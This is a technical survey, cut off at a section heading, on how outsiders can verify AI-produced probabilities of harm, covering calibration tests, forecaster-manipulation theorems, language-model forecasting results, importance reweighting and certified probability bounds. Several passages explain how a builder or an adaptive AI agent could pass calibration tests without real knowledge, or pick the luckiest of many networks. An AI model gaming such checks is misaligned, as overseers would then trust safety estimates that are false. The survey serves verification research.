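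A Bayesian can reach a firmer conclusion from fewer trials by starting with a prior on the probability of harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using what one already knows, and notes that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 300 harmless trials, a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.64%. A builder with strong evidence about the chemistry could justify a much lower figure, but the outsider would then have to accept that evidence as well as the trials.

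### Averages and single queries

An estimator can do very well on average and still fail completely on some kinds of query. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

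Split conformal prediction can guarantee how often a network's error will stay within a given margin overall, however bad the network is. The method measures the size of the network's error on each of 99 cases that played no part in training. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin around the next prediction, so a bad network gets a wide margin. If all 100 cases come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it is within the margin at least 95% of the time.

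No such method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution of data would have to give ranges of infinite average length. This is because the data contain no earlier patient exactly like the new one, and without further assumptions, the new patient's response could be completely different from everyone else's. Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee hardly helps. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, a method can do essentially no better than give everyone 99.5% ranges.

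In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a similar limit for yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, when an outsider wants a range for the outcome's probability. In one possible world, every sequence has a 1% probability of causing harm; in another, 1% of sequences are certain to cause harm and the rest are safe. If no sequence occurs twice, the records from these two worlds look the same, however long they are. A range that has to be right in both worlds must therefore usually include 0 or 1.

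If the true probability is 1% for every sequence, Barber's formula implies that 95% ranges must be at least 10 percentage points wide on average, and 99% ranges at least 50. More data does not lower these minimums. An outsider can get narrower ranges by assuming that similar sequences have similar risks, but a small change to a sequence can turn a harmless product into a dangerous one.

### Calibration within groups

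A more modest aim is calibration within each of a list of groups. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced this idea as multicalibration, according to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023). The groups may overlap, and the estimates must be approximately calibrated in all of them at once. Suppose a network has rated 10,000 sequences at 1%:

| Sequences rated 1% | Number | Harmful | Observed frequency |
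|---|---|---|---|
| From bacteria | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| From viruses | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The network is calibrated overall, but it is not multicalibrated if the list contains bacteria and viruses.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) states the same requirement differently. A simulation replaces each sequence's real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the network's estimate. The estimates are good if no test in an agreed collection can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones by more than a small margin. In the example, the simulation would produce about 10 harmful viral sequences instead of 90, so the estimates would fail a test that counts them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that multicalibration is equivalent to passing every test that uses only group membership, the estimate and the outcome.

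This lets outsiders help by naming groups the builder never considered. But the guarantee covers only groups on the list, and small groups get little protection because one common definition averages a group's error over all sequences with the same estimate. The viral estimates are wrong by 8 percentage points, but viruses are a tenth of the total, so the measured error is 0.8 points. Ten sequences that were all certain to cause harm would add only 0.1 points. The rule of three also applies to each group, so 1,000 harmless viral sequences would support a limit no lower than 0.3% for viruses.

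### Passing a test without knowing anything

A builder may choose a forecaster's numbers just to pass the test. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method that makes a forecaster calibrated, with high probability, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster needs a source of random numbers but no knowledge of the weather beyond the record of past days.

In a simple version of the idea, suppose it has rained on 45% of the days with a 40% forecast and 45% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random for tomorrow. If it rains, the 40% record gets worse if that was the forecast, while the 50% record improves if that was the forecast. A dry day has the opposite effect. With suitable odds, the expected gains and losses roughly cancel whatever the weather does, so the calibration error shrinks over time. The choice must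 be random because otherwise it could happen to rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and stay dry whenever it was not.

Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem isn't limited to calibration, in a theorem restated in Fortnow and Vohra's *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006). Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then some randomised method has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing the test on every sequence of outcomes, without using the true probabilities.

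The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, it could pass by stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does as well whatever nature chooses.

Later results cover tests that never have to finish, provided they are prequential, meaning that the verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids manipulation by requiring the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including what it would predict if events went differently. No ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but the test needs infinitely many outcomes.

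### Ways around the theorems

Restricting the theories a forecaster may use can also help. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Under this restriction, there is a prequential test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be confident of passing if the data are infinite, but manipulation is still possible with finite data.

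Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts are close to the truth. Another method, cross-calibration, checks frequencies separately for each combination of forecasts.

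Such comparisons need far fewer cases when the networks disagree strongly. Suppose network A gives each of 100 sequences a 1% probability of being harmful, and network B gives each 10%. About one sequence should prove harmful if A is right, and about ten if B is right. An outsider who chooses B if at least five prove harmful has less than a 3% chance of choosing wrongly, whichever network is right. But both networks may be wrong, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake they share.

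Fortnow and Vohra study how much computation an ignorant forecaster needs to pass a test without knowing the true probabilities. In one of their tests, the outcomes are 0s and 1s that can encode a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,051 followed by 97 and 83. The test rejects a forecaster only if the outcomes encode a correct factorisation that the forecaster considered very unlikely after seeing the number. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events with very low probabilities rarely happen. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to factor any number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

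They also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, a somewhat more computationally demanding test can catch every ignorant forecaster within that limit. To test a very large network, the outsider would therefore need even more computing power than the builder. These tests catch ignorance only on specially constructed sequences of outcomes. A network with no information about toxins could pass the factoring test every time, because laboratory results don't contain factorisations.

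Economists have also considered replacing tests with contracts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) examines whether an expert's willingness to be paid according to future outcomes shows that the expert can learn. A builder might accept such a contract for common events, but no payment would compensate for an epidemic.

### Why a fixed network is easier to test

The manipulation theorems rely on a forecaster that sees earlier outcomes, adjusts its next forecasts to them and can choose at random. A network with fixed weights and no memory of past results cannot do this. If an outsider draws test cases at random after the builder has fixed the network, ordinary statistics apply, and a good record is evidence of calibration on cases of that kind. An outsider with a copy of the network can also run it on cases that never arose to see what it would have estimated, which a prequential test does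 not allow.

The conditions for manipulation return if the builder keeps adjusting the network to the latest results, or if the system is an AI agent that keeps notes on them. A builder can also try many networks and submit the luckiest. If 2% of the actions that a network approves cause harm, it has a 0.24% chance of completing 299 trials without causing harm. If a builder tests 1,000 such networks, each on its own set of trials, two or three will probably have perfect records. The outsider should therefore run a fresh test on a network chosen beforehand.

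### How good are language models as forecasters?

By 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions about current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by about 20 points. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

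The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair. The objection applies less to live contests such as FutureEval, where people and AI systems compete in the same season.

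Markets are harder to beat. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they took place. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and all four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which used 4,974 questions, the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for an external forecast that the researchers had recalibrated.

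These results are mainly about accuracy, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can score well while being overconfident. Measured calibration varies widely with the type of question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific developments after their training data ended. On multiple-choice questions about mechanisms, the calibration error was 0.033 for GPT-5.4, 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at least 0.2 for the other models. On questions about whether something would prove feasible, every model was overconfident, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31. Good calibration on one type of question therefore doesn't establish good calibration on another, even within science.

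*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. A leading model chose open mathematical conjectures and stated its probability of solving each one. For the 87 conjectures in the analysis, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time. The stated probabilities were more informative as a ranking. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Recalibration could turn such a ranking into useful probabilities, but it requires observed outcomes, which are missing for rare harm.

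More capable models don't always estimate extreme outcomes better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested models on simulated data and on real series such as COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation. The more capable models were better at detecting growth, but they raised their estimates of the worst outcomes too far, which made their forecasts worse in the more common cases where growth stayed moderate. Scores based on a single threshold did not reveal this problem. Overestimating the worst outcomes would make a guardrail too cautious.

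None of these tests comes close to checking probabilities as low as those that matter for catastrophic harm. Even if none of the events in the set of 4,974 questions had happened, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 0.06% on their average probability.

A guardrail also has to estimate how much releasing an answer would change the probability of harm, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters in late 2026. Outcomes can't be used to check the estimate for a single answer, because the guardrail either releases the answer or withholds it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A builder could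 withhold a random sample of the answers that the guardrail would have released and compare the rates of harm. This would measure the average effect of releasing an answer, but if harm is rare, it would again take millions of cases.

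## Can one estimate be re-checked with more computation?

An outsider can check a learned estimate without waiting for real outcomes if they have a formula for the likelihood, or a simulator that generates data from a chosen theory. These checks compare the network's estimate with the exact posterior. They take the prior and the list of theories as given, so they can't show that any of the theories is true.

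### Simulated cases with known answers

A simulator makes test cases cheap. Three million trials would take a laboratory centuries, but a program that simulates 1,000 cases a second would finish in 50 minutes. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a way to use such cases:

1. Draw a parameter θ from the prior.
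2. Simulate data x from θ.
3. Give x to the network and draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior it returns.
4. Count the samples that are below the true θ. This count is the rank of θ.

If the network's posterior is exact, the true θ and the 99 samples all come from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. After thousands of rounds, a histogram of the ranks should be flat. A U shape means the network's posteriors are too narrow, because the true θ too often falls above or below nearly all the samples. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low.

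A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior still passes with a flat histogram, because θ and the samples come from the same distribution. Errors can also cancel out, as they almost do for the earlier network that returned a mean of 0.45x instead of 0.5x. Its samples are too low when x is positive, so the rank of θ tends to be too high, and the reverse happens when x is negative. A tester would need about 80,000 rounds to tell the combined ranks from those of an exact posterior, but only about 400 if they looked at how the errors vary with x. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of what to rank affects which errors the method can detect.

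The method averages over the prior and all the data that the prior might produce, so, as Talts and colleagues warn, it guarantees nothing about any single observation. If one in 10,000 datasets resembled data from a new virus, a network could fail on all of them and the histogram would hardly change.

Local versions try to test the network at the observation of interest. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes local coverage tests, which train a second model to predict coverage at any given x. *L-C2ST* (2023) trains a classifier to distinguish true parameters from the network's samples. If the classifier performs better than chance at the observed x, the network's posterior there is wrong. But these second models also learn from simulations, so they may miss an error at an unusual x for the same reason the network made it.

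*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) tests inference conditional on the observed data by simulating from parameters that are plausible given those data, rather than from the whole prior. This makes the test cases more relevant, but they may leave out a theory if the parameters come from a network that has missed it.

### Reweighting the network's samples

With a formula for the likelihood, an outsider can check and correct one particular estimate by importance sampling. They draw samples of θ from the network's posterior, q(θ|x), and give each sample the weight

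w = p(θ) × p(x|θ) / q(θ|x).

The weight of a sample θ is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave to θ. If the network is exact, all the weights are equal. If it gives a theory too little probability, that theory's samples get larger weights to make up for it.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is roughly the number of exact samples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted samples do. Dividing it by the number of samples drawn gives the sample efficiency, which is 100% for an exact network.

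The DNA example shows the correction at work. One network gave the mildly toxic theory a fifth of its correct weight, which lowered the harm bound from 2% to 0.1%. In 1,000 samples from that network, the expected numbers are:

| | Inert | Mildly toxic | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 928 | 45 | 28 |
| Relative weight of each sample | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Share after reweighting | 79% | 19% | 2% |
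| Exact posterior | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The efficiency is about 67%. The mildly toxic theory returns to the credible set, and the bound goes back up to 2%. With three theories, the outsider could apply Bayes' rule directly, but reweighting also works when there are too many theories to list.

The work is divided much as it is between a SAT solver and its checker. An untrusted network proposes theories, and a separate calculation, which the outsider can write and run, determines how much weight each theory gets.

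### Black holes as a test case

The best-developed example comes from gravitational waves, ripples in space that detectors such as LIGO and Virgo record when black holes merge. Physicists want the posterior for about 15 parameters, including the black holes' masses, spins and distance. *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (Dax, 2021) introduced DINGO, a network that cut the time needed to compute this posterior from about a day to 20 seconds.

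Physicists can simulate the signal for any choice of parameters and calculate the likelihood of the recording, given a statistical model of the detector noise. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used this likelihood to reweight 100,000 DINGO samples for each event. They compared the results for two events with those from a slow standard method. For one of them, GW151012, DINGO's largest error in any parameter was about 27 times the level at which physicists treat two posteriors as indistinguishable. Reweighting reduced the largest error to about that level.

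They then analysed 42 events with two models of the signal. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the faster model.

| Data | Sample efficiency | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 42 events | 10.9% and 4.4% | |
| GW200129 | 0.1% and 0.4% | Detector glitch, and a signal that neither model may describe well |
| GW200322 | 0.0% and 0.1% | May be only noise |
| Glitch with no signal | about 0.001% | Unlike the training data |
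| Data altered to deceive the network | 0.006% | Deliberate attack |

In the last test, Dax and colleagues altered random noise until a version of DINGO returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914, a real event. The network's output alone would not have revealed that the input was altered noise. The same version had an efficiency of 1.48% on the real recording, about 250 times its efficiency on the altered noise.

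Even an efficiency of a few per cent is useful, because the outsider can draw more samples. *BilbyFlow* (2026) treats about 1% or more as good. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 4.2% on 48 events for a newer version of DINGO, compared with 1.4% for a simpler network on 30 of them. It also notes that efficiency falls when the models of the signal or noise are wrong, so a low figure could be due to either the network or those models.

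Checking an estimate can take much longer than producing it. In the hardest case in *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026), a network produced a million samples within 80 seconds, and reweighting them took about 12 hours of processor time. The sampling efficiency was only 0.2%, but reweighting still removed most of the error in the estimated masses.

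Reweighting relies on the likelihood being correct. Kofler and colleagues say that the 2022 study handled one factor in its likelihood incorrectly, which probably lowered its efficiencies. Reweighting could not have corrected that mistake, because it moves every estimate towards what the likelihood formula implies.

### The theory that no sample contains

Importance sampling can be dangerous because it misses any region to which the network gives no probability. Suppose the exact posterior has two equally large peaks, or modes, and harm is impossible in the first and certain in the second, so the probability of harm is 50%. Suppose the network reproduces the first mode perfectly but gives the second no probability.

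Within the first mode, the network's probabilities are exactly twice the correct ones, because it has put everything there. Prior times likelihood equals p(x) × p(θ|x), where p(x) is the total probability that the theories give to the data. The weight of every sample is therefore

w = p(x) × p(θ|x) / (2 × p(θ|x)) = p(x)/2.

All the weights are equal, so the efficiency is 100%. No sample comes from the second mode, so the reweighted probability of harm is 0.

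A worse network can therefore have a higher efficiency. In the DNA example, the network that gave the mildly toxic theory too little weight had an efficiency of 67%, and reweighting corrected its estimate. A network that omits this theory but gets the ratio of the other two right has an efficiency of 100%, and its harm bound stays at 0.1%.

Trained networks do fail like this. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) trained networks on a distribution with eight modes, using a method that tolerates omissions. Some networks covered only two modes and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, yet their efficiencies were between 91% and 97%. A different measure of efficiency would reveal the problem, but as *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) explains, it requires samples from the exact distribution.

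DINGO can miss a mode, because the loss used in neural posterior estimation, its training method, allows it to give a possible region a tiny probability. Dax and colleagues argue that it should not miss modes, because the loss rules out a probability of exactly zero. If a network gives the second mode a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have a 90% chance of missing it. If one sample does land there, it gets a million times the weight of each of the others, and the effective sample size drops from 100,000 to about 1. Dax and colleagues acknowledge that DINGO occasionally samples some regions far too rarely. When efficiency is low, they recommend checking whether the average weight stabilizes as the number of samples grows.

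Another precaution is to draw some samples from outside the network's distribution. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026) draws 60% of its samples from the network, 30% from a widened version of the network's distribution and 10% evenly from the whole range the prior allows. This works best with few parameters. A mode that spans a tenth of the range in each of six parameters fills a millionth of the whole space, so 10,000 samples drawn evenly from that space would have a 99% chance of missing it.

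Xu proposes searching for modes directly, by starting from many random points and moving towards higher probability. The search used a few per cent of the computation needed for training. In 16 of 60 tests, the method's own check found no problem with its answer, and 15 of those 16 answers were accurate to within one percentage point. The method worked much less well on a cluster of 13 atoms, where each search found fewer than 450 of about 1,500 stable arrangements.

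Xu also proves that no method of this kind can certify that nothing is missing. After any finite number of evaluations, a narrow mode containing almost all the probability could still lie between the points the search has examined.

### Bounds from above and below

The missing mode would be obvious if the outsider knew p(x), called the evidence. In the example with two modes, the average weight is half the evidence, so half the posterior must be missing. Nobody can calculate the evidence exactly for realistic problems, but *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) shows how to obtain upper and lower bounds on it when the data come from a simulator.

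The lower bound uses a sampling method whose estimates of the evidence are correct on average. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate has less than a 1 in k chance of being more than k times too high. But it can easily be far too low, for instance if the samples miss a mode. To reduce this risk, the method moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps.

For the upper bound, the method runs backwards, from the posterior to the prior. This gives an estimate of 1/p(x) that is correct on average, so the resulting estimate of p(x) is unlikely to be much too low. But the backward run has to start from an exact sample of the posterior, which the outsider doesn't have.

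The θ that generated a simulated dataset is an exact sample from the posterior for that dataset, because drawing θ from the prior and then x from θ produces each pair with the same probability as drawing x first and then θ from its exact posterior. With a real recording, nobody knows which θ produced it, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound for real data. A lower bound on the evidence only requires finding values of θ that fit the data well, but an upper bound requires showing that there are no others.

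The bounds must be very close together to reveal a dangerous omission. Grosse and colleagues consider an error of a few nats in the logarithm of the evidence unimportant for comparing models. Missing half the posterior changes that logarithm by only 0.69 nats, and missing 1% changes it by 0.01.

On real data, the lower bound can still reveal a bad network. If another method's estimate of the evidence is twice the estimate from the network's samples, and random error cannot explain the difference, the network has missed part of the distribution. If the two estimates agree, both methods may still have missed the same mode.

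### Consistency checks on real data

Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

p(x) = p(θ) × p(x|θ) / p(θ|x).

The left-hand side doesn't contain θ, so the right-hand side must be the same for every theory. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) puts the network's posterior into this formula and trains the network to reduce how much the right-hand side varies between theories. This training can use real data because it doesn't require the true parameters. In the experiments, it made networks much more accurate on data unlike their simulations.

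The formula is the same as the one for importance weights, so if the theories come from the network, it also misses those to which the network gives no probability. An outsider can avoid this by choosing a theory to test. In the example with two modes, testing one theory from each mode would reveal the error, because the network gives the second mode no probability and the formula would divide by zero. A biologist who suspected that a DNA sequence might recombine with a virus could test that theory in the same way, provided the theory specified the probability of the laboratory results.

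### Does a language predictor have a likelihood or a simulator?

All these methods need a likelihood the outsider can calculate or a simulator they can run. Gravitational-wave physicists have both because they have equations for the signal and a statistical model of the noise. The Predictor in Scientist AI does not come with such a likelihood or simulator.

The likelihood of the statement "this sequence is harmless" is the probability of all the documents and measurements in the dataset if the statement is true. A complete theory of the world could supply that probability, but countless theories are compatible with the statement. Calculating the likelihood would mean averaging over all of them, which nobody can do, and that is why the network is needed.

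The outsider could get the missing probabilities from the Predictor. Suppose, as before, that it gives a 10% probability that the product binds to human cells. Suppose it also gives a 90% probability that a laboratory test would be positive if the product binds, and 5% if it doesn't. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If the Predictor's own estimate after a positive test is 30%, its estimates contradict one another. An estimate of 67% would be consistent with the others, but, as with the Explainer's statements, they could still be wrong. A learned likelihood is also a weaker standard than an exact one. In the self-consistency experiments, networks trained with a learned likelihood were less robust than those trained with a known one.

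A language model could act as a simulator by inventing case histories with known answers. But if the Predictor did well on these cases, that would show only that its estimates match the language model's assumptions about the world.

Narrow subjects are more promising. If engineers have a reliable simulator of how a gas spreads through a building, testers could describe simulated sensor readings in words, state the prior, and ask the Predictor where the leak is. They could then run simulation-based calibration on its answers and, if the simulator also has a calculable likelihood, re-check individual answers. This would test whether the Predictor follows Bayes' rule on that subject. Nobody has a simulator good enough to run this test for a new virus in a human body.

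## Can a calculated probability carry a certificate?

A builder can certify a limit on the probability of harm if somebody has written down the whole model behind it. An outsider can then check a proof about that model without relying on a track record or trusting the program that did the calculation.

The simplest such model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Suppose a laboratory process has two working states, s0 and s1, and ends in either harm or safety.

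| From | To s0 | To s1 | To harm | To safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The builder claims that the probability of ever reaching harm is at most 0.07 from s0 and at most 0.13 from s1. To check this, the outsider looks one step ahead and uses the claimed limits for whatever comes after:

- From s0: 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065, which is below 0.07.
- From s1: 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.128, which is below 0.13.

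This is enough to prove both limits. The argument works by counting steps, so it isn't circular even though the outsider uses the limits to test the limits. Within zero steps, the probability of harm from either working state is 0. If the limits hold for harm within n steps, then the probabilities for n + 1 steps are at most 0.065 and 0.128, so the limits hold there too. They therefore hold for any number of steps. The outsider never has to calculate the exact probabilities, which are 0.0625 and 0.125.

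If any of the claimed limits is too low, the check fails in at least one state. With limits of 0.06 for s0 and 0.13 for s1, for example, it fails at s0 because 0.5 × 0.13 is 0.065, which is more than 0.06. The check can also reject correct limits, such as 0.07 for s0 and 0.2 for s1, because 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1, which is more than 0.07. The builder may need a long calculation to find limits that pass in every state, but the outsider only has to go through the states once.

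### Fixed-point certificates

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) extends this check to Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses between actions in each state. The checker tests every available action, so the limit holds whatever the agent does. Suppose an AI system in s1 could also take a shortcut that leads to s0 with probability 0.9, to harm with 0.05 and to safety with 0.05. This action gives 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.113, which is still below 0.13. The outsider can accept the limits without knowing which action the system will choose or how its network works.

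Reversing the inequalities is not enough to prove a lower limit. If a safe state always leads back to itself, any claimed probability of harm there is the same after one step, so even a claim of 100% would pass. The certificate must therefore also give a finite limit on the number of steps to harm from each state with a claimed probability above zero. A safe state that only leads back to itself cannot have such a limit, because the limit would have to be at least one larger than itself. Safety claims usually need upper limits, which are simpler to certify.

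Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models. They proved in Isabelle that the certificates are sound and generated a verified checker that uses exact fractions. Together, two methods produced certified upper and lower limits for roughly 90% of more than 400 test problems, with the limits at most about one part in a million apart. Storm's usual floating-point method often produced invalid certificates because rounding errors violated the certificates' inequalities. Rounding in the safe direction and taking smaller steps towards the answer made many more of them valid. Checking certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

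Producing a certificate usually made Storm's calculation take up to four times as long. The verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. With more than 10 million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. A model with only 24 yes-or-no variables can have over 16 million states, so a certificate with a number for every state soon becomes impractical. Outsiders also have to trust the unverified code that turns a short description of the model into a list of states.

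### Certificates proposed by a neural network

A formula can sometimes replace the list. Suppose a hospital has k doses of an antidote. Each week it gains one dose with probability 3/4 or loses one with probability 1/4. Let V(k) = (1/3)ᵏ, which is 1 when the hospital has run out. The average value of V a week later is

3/4 × (1/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/4 × (1/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/3)ᵏ × (1/4 + 3/4) = (1/3)ᵏ.

One line of algebra shows that V doesn't rise on average from any of the infinitely many states, so V(k) is an upper limit on the probability of ever running out. With five doses, the limit is 1/243, or about 0.4%.

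V is a supermartingale, like the quantity W in the proof of the posterior-based harm bound. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 wherever harm has occurred, and must not rise on average before harm occurs. The list of limits for the Markov chain meets these conditions, with a value of 1 for harm and 0 for safety.

Few realistic systems have such a convenient formula, but a neural network can learn a suitable function. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) uses networks this way and compares them with linear functions. In one of its examples, the true probability of failure changes in steps, which a single straight line fits poorly. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) describes how to train a network on samples of a system's behaviour and then verify it by interval-bound propagation, which calculates ranges layer by layer. Verification is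 essential because the network might meet the conditions at every sampled point but break them in between. The paper's method also works for systems controlled by a neural network.

An outsider has to trust the arithmetic and the model of the system, but not the network that proposes the certificate. If the network was trained badly, the verification fails. The Markov chain shows how a learned estimate could become a proof. Suppose a network estimates the probability of harm at 0.06 from s0 and 0.12 from s1, both slightly too low. The check fails because 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.1 is 0.124, which is more than 0.12. If the builder raises both estimates by 10%, to 0.066 and 0.132, the one-step results are 0.066 and 0.1264. Neither exceeds its estimate, so the check succeeds.

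The same method wouldn't work for the 0.8% that a language-based estimator gives for a DNA sequence, because the outsider would have no table of transition probabilities to put into the inequalities.

### Turning a posterior into a count

A Bayesian estimate also requires weighing several theories against the data. For models with yes-or-no variables, this calculation reduces to model counting, which means counting the solutions of a logical formula. In weighted model counting, each variable has a probability of being true, and a solution's weight is the product of the probabilities of its values. A program then adds up the weights of all the solutions. Sang, Beame and Kautz proposed doing Bayesian inference this way in 2005.

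The first DNA example, with an inert theory A and an active theory B, needs five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| b | Theory B is correct | 0.1 |
| dA | Theory A would produce the observed data | 0.02 |
| dB | Theory B would produce the observed data | 0.06 |
| hA | Harm would follow under theory A | 0.001 |
| hB | Harm would follow under theory B | 0.2 |

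The formula (b ∨ dA) ∧ (¬b ∨ dB) is true exactly when the correct theory produces the observed data. To require harm as well, the builder adds the clauses (b ∨ hA) ∧ (¬b ∨ hB). The two weighted counts are

- data: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.024
- data and harm: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.001218.

Dividing the second count by the first gives 0.051, the same 5% that Bayes' rule gives. If both counts had certificates, the outsider would have a certified posterior probability of harm, given the listed theories and their numbers.

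### Certified counters

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, describe a certificate format called CPOG. An untrusted program, D4, first rewrites the formula as a graph from which the count is easy to calculate. For the data formula above, the graph could represent

(¬b ∧ dA) ∨ (b ∧ dB).

The parts joined by ∧ have no variables in common, so we can multiply their probabilities. The parts joined by ∨ cannot both be true, because one requires b to be false and the other requires it to be true, so we can add their probabilities. This directly gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06.

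The certificate contains the graph and a proof that the graph and the original formula have the same solutions. The proof's steps are much like those of a SAT certificate. If D4 left out the branch for theory B, the proof would fail. The checker also confirms that the parts of each ∧ and ∨ are separate as required.

Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier system for certifying such graphs could accept incorrect graphs because it allowed RAT steps, which can remove solutions. For example, the formula x₁ ∨ x₃ has six solutions over the variables x₁, x₂ and x₃. Adding the clause x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ is a valid RAT step, but it leaves only four. If each variable were true with probability 1/2, the formula's calculated probability would fall from 75% to 50%. The researchers confirmed that the system's checker would accept this mistake, and fixed the problem by allowing only RUP steps.

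The tests of CPOG used 180 formulas from the 2022 model-counting competitions. D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and CPOG fully certified 111 of those. The median time to produce and check a certificate was 12.5 times as long as D4 had taken, and some of the proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes. For another seven formulas, CPOG proved that every solution in the graph was genuine but not that the graph included them all, which gives only a lower limit on the count. A lower limit on the harmful outcomes doesn't cap the probability of harm, but a builder could cap it by applying the proof to the outcomes without harm.

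These times are for a fast checker written in C that nobody has proved correct. Bryant and colleagues also wrote a checker in Lean, proved it correct, and tested it on 90 of the smaller problems. On those that took the C checker more than a tenth of a second, the Lean checker typically took about 3.5 times as long. *count-catcher* (2026) turns counting certificates into Lean theorems.

### Approximate counts

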